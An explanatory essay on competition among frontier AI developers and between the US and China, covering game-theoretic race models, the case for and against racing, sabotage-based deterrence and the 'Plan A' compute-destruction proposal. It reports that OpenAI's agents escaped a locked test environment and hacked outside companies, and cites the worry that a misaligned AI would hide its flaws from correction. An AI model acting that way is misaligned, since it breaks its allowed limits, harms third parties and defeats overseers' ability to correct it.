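# Cooperation and Rivalry among AI Developers: How Competition over Advanced AI Could Be Governed

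## What does it mean to say AI developers are racing?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba some way behind. They compete for customers, researchers, computing power and the technical lead.

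Competition between companies usually serves the public well. The worry with AI is that careful testing takes time and money, so a company that skimps on it may get to market first, and the resulting damage could fall on people who never bought the product. Some proposals would have each developer or country protect itself by getting ahead of the others, or by deterring or disabling them. Others would have several developers accept common limits and check on one another. The choice between these approaches depends a good deal on what kind of contest the developers are in, and people use the word "race" for more than one kind.

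### Who competes, and for what

The closest rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was the bigger business for years, but Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August.

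The latest revenue figures are $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026) and about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). They aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (iXBT, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). The order could also change again, since OpenAI has cut prices aggressively and regained momentum (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and Anthropic's quarterly growth has slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

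Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense. The company has committed more than $600 billion to about eight partners over a decade, and it owes much of that money whether or not it uses the machines, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a breakdown on the news site bdnews24. A developer with such commitments would still have to pay for hardware it had ordered to move quickly, even if it decided to slow down. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together had $230 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

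Skilled researchers are scarce too, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described industry groups competing for them years before the present boom. A technical lead tends not to last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek had R1, which worked in a similar way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses this as its main example of how knowledge leaks. OpenAI had kept quiet about its methods, but competitors could see from the release alone that the approach worked.

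### Why being first can cost safety

A race here means a contest in which being first, or ahead, is valuable enough that parties accept risks they would otherwise avoid. It can go on indefinitely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, sets out the problem and allows for a perpetual race in which companies try to stay in front.

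In the mechanism they describe, one company shifts resources from safety work to speed. This improves its expected place in the ranking and worsens its rivals' places, which gives the rivals a reason to make the same shift. Once every company has done so, the ranking is roughly unchanged and all the systems are riskier.

Companies can do this partly because others bear some of the harm when something fails. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that an actor doesn't take into account when deciding what to do. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall cars in 2018, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people who had bought the cars. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios recounts in *AI labs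 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by lowering safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They also concede that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak, since latecomers can use the leader's research. Anthropic's rise is some evidence for that, because its chatbot came out after OpenAI's. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI largely through its coding tools, so a lead in one area was still very lucrative.

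### Two games with different remedies

Game theory makes the problem more exact. Imagine two developers, A and B, each of which either takes care or cuts corners. The numbers below are invented, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma they might look like this:

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

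If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut corners and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

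Now change what a developer gets for cutting corners while the other takes care, from 5 to 2. Perhaps customers avoid the careless company, or an accident would hurt it as badly as anyone. The game becomes a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone:

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
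| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by matching B's choice, since taking care gives A a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if B takes care, and cutting corners gives A 1 rather than 0 if B cuts corners. There are two equilibria, one where both take care and one where both cut corners, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Askell and colleagues give the general rule that A should take care if its expected payoff from doing so exceeds its expected payoff from cutting corners. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, then in the stag hunt this means 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which is true whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma it means 3p > 5p + (1 − p), or 3p > 4p + 1, which no probability satisfies. Even if A were certain that B would take care, A would get 5 by cutting corners and only 3 by taking care.

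Developers in a stag hunt need reasons to trust one another, such as open safety practices and inspections, while developers in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any developer that cuts corners. Cutting corners then yields 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a careless one, while taking care yields 3 or 0. Taking care is better in both cases, so the developers don't need to trust each other. If the fine instead applies only to a developer that breaks an agreement while the other keeps it, the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival still falls from 5 to 2, but the dilemma becomes the stag hunt above, and the developers still have to build trust.

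If a fine is too small, the stable outcome can be for one developer to cut corners while the other stays careful. With a fine of 1.5, a developer that cuts corners alone gets 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both were careful. But if both cut corners, each gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 that a careful developer gets against a careless one.

Askell and colleagues point out that any solution to a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone unsure which game developers are playing therefore has a reason to favour changing the payoffs, if anyone can. Repeated dealings can partly change them, because a company that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

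A bare promise does much less. In the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't change either side's incentives, and each side knows that the other would gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when the side making it will later benefit from breaking it. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project which shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would have to keep that promise when it had the most to lose by doing so.

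Axios calls the race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat. But that description fits both tables, since the lone careful developer gets 0 in each. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would press ahead even when sure that its rivals had slowed. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to pace development, which is good evidence that many insiders would prefer joint restraint. It is much weaker evidence about what their employers would do once their rivals had slowed.

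Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, treat capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This division seems sensible, but it isn't sharp. When they had an AI model match 604 risks involving several strategic actors to six standard games, with instructions to be inclusive, the average risk fitted about three. The game can also change over time. Askell and colleagues expect the temptation to cheat to grow when the front-runners are close together, as OpenAI and Anthropic now are.

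Both tables simplify a great deal. A company can be more or less careful, it may be careless without meaning to, and its rivals may misread what it has done.

### Most arrangements are mixtures

In an adversarial structure, each party seeks security by outrunning, deterring or disabling the others, while in a cooperative structure several parties accept common limits, checks or shares of the gains. Real companies do some of both. Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, but it also sells Anthropic computing under commitments worth about $114.5 billion and has committed to invest up to $40 billion in it. Google therefore benefits when Anthropic does well, which softens the rivalry, but a shareholding by itself doesn't oblige either company to test its models.

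Business scholars call rivalry with cooperative elements "coopetition". Askell and colleagues want something similar for AI safety, with companies meeting a common minimum standard for responsible development while still competing in research. They cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect plants and share good practice. Observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, possibly because a government regulator backs the institute and can impose sanctions. If so, the institute's success is partly due to sanctions changing the operators' payoffs, as well as to trust.

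Cooperation between rivals isn't good in itself. Companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices.

### Does calling it a race make it one?

The race framing took hold around 2017. That year, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with both and argues that the "arms race" narrative creates risks of its own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the rhetoric. They were concerned about corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

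Companies have found the rhetoric of a race with China useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. It also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project"; one official concluded this was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, so the article doesn't independently confirm his earlier view.

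Arbel and Tokson explain how talk of a race could start one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which leaves both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson add that AI has no finish line, so a temporary lead brings little advantage.

The obvious objection is that developers face competitive pressure whether or not anyone calls it a race. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes the pressure to the advantage of reaching AGI first, which would push each side to launch an unsafe system before the other could. The employees who signed the petition say "intense competitive pressure" keeps their companies from slowing down alone, and OpenAI's price cuts can be explained without any theory about China. Even a race with no finish line can reward haste. Arbel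 and Tokson themselves grant that normal competitive pressures would continue without the race framing. They expect that developers would then spend more time on testing, if only to avoid liability, but they offer little evidence for that.

The payoff tables show where each side has a point. Talk affects p, which represents what developers expect of one another. In the stag hunt above, enough talk of a ruthless rival could push p below one half, and both developers would then cut corners even though each would prefer that both be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers cut corners whatever p is, so changing the vocabulary wouldn't help. Askell and colleagues, who model companies as seeking only profit, still accept a version of the critics' worry. They warn that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling.

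### Companies and countries

Much of the talk about an AI race concerns the United States and China, and people easily conflate that race with the one between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same government and courts, which could change their incentives, but no authority has that power over the American and Chinese governments. The stakes also differ. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, whereas a government may fear for its security, and that fear is central to the case for trying to win.

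Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the security case for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) are also reasons not to race. Someone who thinks the United States should race presumably believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because a rival would have strong reason to stop the leader. They also warn that a race could lead to loss of control of the systems and undermine liberal democracy.

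It is also unclear whether both countries are pursuing the same goal. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real but that key elements of the American story about it need a closer look. If Beijing isn't rushing to build AGI, the United States would give up less by showing restraint than the race story implies. Beijing could still change its mind, which is again a commitment problem.

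In practice the two contests are hard to separate. A safety rule that bound every American developer equally would ease the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, but the standard objection to such a rule is about China. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Whether that was true depended on what Chinese developers could and would do, and hardly at all on how much American companies trusted one another. An agreement among the American companies could therefore work as they intended without answering the objection.

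## What is the case for trying to win?

Most people who want the United States, or a particular company, to win the AI race accept that racing is risky, but they think losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world depends on building it before China does.

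### Can a small lead become a large one?

A few months' lead doesn't matter much in most industries, and DeepSeek took only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. For a lead in AI to last, something has to widen it. The mechanism usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each generation builds a better one in less time than the last took. A developer that started this process a few months early could be several generations ahead by the time its rival began.

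The leader's government would then have to turn better AI into military power before anyone caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways analysts think this could happen. An AI might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate everyone else.

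Each step is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Even brilliant designs also take time to procure and manufacture. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, partly because spies might soon wipe out its lead. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is little evidence either way, and a government may not want to bet its survival on Fearon being right.

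### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner also thinks a comfortable lead would make AI safer. The leader could give up part of that lead to work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and still finish first, which developers who are nearly tied can't do. Whether this works depends mostly on how long the lead is and how long the safety work takes.

The American lead over China is perhaps eight months, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay critical of a proposed US–China agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who helped write that agreement, thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he says that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. If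 he's right, the leader would use up its lead before it solved alignment.

A defender of racing could reply that AI systems would do most of the research. Kokotajlo imagines them thinking at 100 times human speed, which would let them do about 67 years of thinking in eight months. But the leader would have to trust the systems doing the work. Kokotajlo's main worry is that a capable misaligned AI would hide its flaws until nobody could correct them, and more thinking by that AI wouldn't help.

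The argument also depends on the leader being responsible enough to slow down when it should. Most developers presumably consider themselves responsible, so the argument gives them a reason to speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that neither has much of a lead to give up by slowing down.

### Would restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

A careful company that slows down alone may lose its customers and staff to a careless one. Experts cited by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, say this is why no single company can credibly slow down. They say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every developer to the same rules at the same time, and they don't conclude that everyone should race. The risk of losing customers and staff therefore supports racing only if common rules are out of reach.

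The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has put the case for countries bluntly, warning that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

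This argument has two premises, that China would carry on if the United States stopped and that a Chinese lead would be especially bad. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), whose author is otherwise sympathetic to slowing down, gives a reason to believe the second. It says that if China gained a decisive strategic advantage, the likely result would be a single global dictator.

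The claim that China would carry on is weaker. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Kokotajlo says its developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now favours regulating in America first, then inviting China to match it. That approach seems good for a short pause. A longer pause would be riskier, because China already leads in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots, and it might learn to do without American research.

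In its public statements, the US administration has sided with those who want to race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was "leading China, and all others". He also said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. The administration had earlier promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In 2024, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

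In practice, the administration has restricted what developers release. Nolan recounts that over the summer it forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government that wants to win can evidently still hold its own companies back when their products alarm it. But the administration acted case by case and published few rules, so the companies had little assurance about how it would treat their rivals.

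### Does competition itself make AI safer?

Some people think rivalry is good for everyone, including those who never expect to win. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that companies large and small should be free to build AI as fast as they can. He also suspected that some supporters of regulation wanted to shut out competitors. Anthropic applies the argument to safety. Its company values include igniting a "race to the top on safety", in the hope that rivals will have to copy a company that succeeds with safer products.

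Competition probably rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice. A business won't keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, no customer could have seen the danger and switched to another developer.

Kokotajlo suggests that rivalry could improve safety if developers had to publish what they were doing in their research data centres. Each would then have an incentive to persuade regulators that a competitor's work was dangerous, like opposing lawyers in court. This scrutiny would depend on all the developers being under the same publishing rule.

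### A prize that invites attack

The case for racing has a problem whether or not superintelligence would let the United States dominate China. If it would, and Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, by force if necessary. States have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. If superintelligence wouldn't bring that kind of dominance, China has less reason to attack, but then coming second isn't a disaster and the United States has less reason to accept the dangers of racing.

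In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman focus on the danger that a race could provoke an attack and on its risks to human control and liberal democracy. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, but they doubt that the prize is so large, whereas Katzke and Futerman accept that it is and show that this makes racing dangerous. They add that a race would undermine AI safety research and speed up military AI, which could leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis. They also think supporters of racing neglect the alternatives, mainly international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

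A rival can be dangerous even if it is wrong about what winning would bring. Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. The United States could therefore run much of the risk of being attacked while pursuing an advantage it never gets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that rivals would try to stop a leader and build a strategy around that expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They oppose an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence because they don't expect China to wait for it to succeed. But they doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, since militaries want the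 capabilities, such as hacking, that should trigger a pause.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States starts a project that looks likely to produce superintelligence. China then has to worry that the project will succeed and leave it at America's mercy, or that the Americans will lose control of the AI, which would harm China as well. Either fear is enough to make China act against the project.

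China would begin with espionage, to learn what the US project was doing and where it was vulnerable. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data or the model, or have hackers sabotage the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, China could openly attack the project's power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain by starting a bid for dominance.

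Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to be stable because sabotage is easier than defence. A frontier project needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many employees, and it would be very hard to protect them all. Burying the data centres would add years and great expense. The threat of sabotage is also more believable than nuclear retaliation in one way, because a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by striking back, whereas a country that disables a rival's project removes the danger it feared.

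To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Inspection would let rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work.

That last distinction may be the hardest part. Satellite images can show how many missiles and bombers a country has, but not whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. Existing tests of what AI systems can do are also imprecise. A government relying on espionage might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

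Even with perfect information, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as going too far. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be starting an intelligence explosion because these agents now do so much AI engineering, yet nobody would treat every coding agent as grounds for an attack. A low threshold would make ordinary business a target, but if the threshold is high, the developer may have copied the finished model somewhere safe before its rival acts.

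Escalation is another concern. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, so the threat might be real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are fairly sympathetic to deterrence, which, unlike a race, would slow both sides down, but they expect it to delay AI rather than stop it permanently. Better security at AI companies is usually welcome, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

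### Using the threat to hold up an agreement

Sabotage can also support a deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, but does not predict, a scenario known as Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement would let both countries keep building data centres, which is dangerous because an intelligence explosion would be faster if the agreement later collapsed. In Forethought's calculation, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such increases by 2033 would make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four by 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two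 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China would each give the other the means to destroy any data centres it built after the deal. Kokotajlo would use two methods together. Each country's chips would need a code sent regularly by the other country to keep running. Both countries would also build their new data centres abroad, for example America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. If the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

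In *Superintelligence Strategy*, sabotage replaces an agreement, and each side has to find its own way into the other's data centres. Under Plan A, the two sides work together to build weak points into the data centres. This makes an attack more reliable and probably less bloody, but it also makes attacking more damaging to the attacker, who can expect to lose its own data centres in return.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching nuclear strikes, but under Plan A the same fear might stop China from punishing an American violation, because China would lose its own data centres too. Let *c* be what a country would lose if its data centres were destroyed, *L* what it would lose if the other's forbidden project ended in disaster for it, and *q* its estimate of the chance of that disaster. If destroying the data centres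 would reliably prevent the disaster, the country should carry out the threat only when *qL* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a tenth of *L*, it has to think disaster more than 10% likely. The threat would weaken as the deal made people richer and AI spread through the economy, because *c* would rise relative to *L*. If *c* reached half of *L*, the country would have to think disaster more than 50% likely.

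Kokotajlo wants the damage to be severe so that governments don't wreck each other's data centres over a tariff, and he thinks they would still act if they were frightened enough. That is plausible for a flagrant attempt to build superintelligence, but a violator would presumably try to look innocent. Forethought adds that even a few days' delay could be too long, since the violator might copy its model elsewhere before the destruction began. To prevent rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone checked it.

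*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they get that far. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The author also notes that radar can confirm a missile launch, whereas confirming an AI emergency might depend on a panel of experts who disagree, and adds that a country that relied less on AI than its rival might trigger the destruction on purpose to gain an advantage. A member of the plan's team replied that openness plus the threat would still be clearly better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better system. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

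### What a defender of racing can answer

A supporter of racing might say that there are outcomes between total dominance and a small prize. The winner could gain a great deal of wealth and military strength without being able to disarm its rivals, and the rivals might tolerate that. The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply, and probably closer to what most governments expect of AI. But a supporter who makes it can no longer claim that national survival depends on winning, which was the main justification for risking a loss of control.

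The supporter could also doubt that China would strike. Chinese leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and attacking a nuclear power is frightening. But a president who announces that whoever wins AI wins everything makes the stakes harder for Beijing to overlook. The plan would also require Chinese leaders to stay unworried until the United States succeeded.

A better reply for supporters of racing is that the United States has to compare racing with its real alternatives. If China would race regardless, American restraint wouldn't remove the danger of war or of uncontrolled AI, and it might let a worse government take the lead. Katzke and Futerman's argument shows that both countries would be better off if neither raced, not that one should stop while the other continues. The strength of this reply depends on whether China is racing and whether the two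 countries could check on each other. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is currently weak.

Finally, a lead could help the United States get a deal. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. On this view, the United States should stay ahead for now and negotiate from strength. It would then have to stop while it was winning, when stopping looks least attractive. Forethought worries that under Plan A China would nearly catch up in computing power, and in algorithms as well because developers would have to publish them. If the deal later collapsed, the United States would have given up the lead that persuaded China to negotiate.

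## When does self-interest lead to restraint?

Slowing down may be in a developer's own interest if an AI disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. Whether it is depends on how much the developer would gain by pressing ahead, how likely a disaster is and what it expects its rivals to do. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how these factors interact. Nobody knows the true values of the models' inputs, so the models can't predict what OpenAI or China will do. They are better for working out which conditions favour restraint, and some of the results are unexpected.

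### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

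Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering s makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). For two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster.

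A larger μ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety helps less. With μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

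Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities tends to make disaster more likely. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. Between bitter rivals (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster. This result expresses Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable lead mathematically.

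Developers can sometimes reduce the risk by sharing information about their capabilities. Even in this model, public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites other work in which a developer that overestimates its rival puts too much into speed, or in which one that learns it is far behind gives up, lowering the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model also doesn't let a team hold back on condition that another does, because teams choose their safety levels once and can't react to one another.

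### Five ways to make care more attractive

Askell and colleagues ask what would make a developer more willing to cooperate. In the two-developer tables from the first section, call a developer's payoffs *a* if both take care, *b* if it takes care alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone and *d* if both cut corners. With p again standing for the chance that its rival takes care, the earlier rule for taking care becomes

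pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and each of them changes one term:

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A rival opens its safety practices to outsiders |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A careful developer keeps its customers when its rival rushes |
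| Low advantage | *c* falls | A regulator fines the developer that cheats |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Courts make careless developers pay for accidents |

In the stag hunt, raising *a* from 3 to 4 lowers the trust a developer needs from 50% to 33%. Lowering *c* by one point has the same effect, and so does raising *b* or lowering *d* by half a point. A developer that sees its rival's incentives improve also has more reason to trust it.

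In the prisoner's dilemma, only a change to *a* or *c* can make joint care last. Making joint carelessness worse isn't enough. If *d* fell from 1 to −10, a developer facing a careful rival would still cut corners, because it would still get 5 instead of 3. It would take care only if it expected the rival to be careless, so the likely result is one careful developer and one careless one.

That result assumes that a disaster happens only if both developers are careless, which may not be true of AI. If one careless developer can ruin both, fear of disaster lowers *c* as well as *d*.

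### Two firms and a moving safety limit

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and they can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability keeps level with the threshold.

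There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, there is a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

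The simplest case is a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, and measured against its current profit, each firm gets

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever, and
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an additional discount rate because later profits are less likely to arrive.

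Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possibilities into three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the two firms can't sustain pacing from a tie at the threshold.
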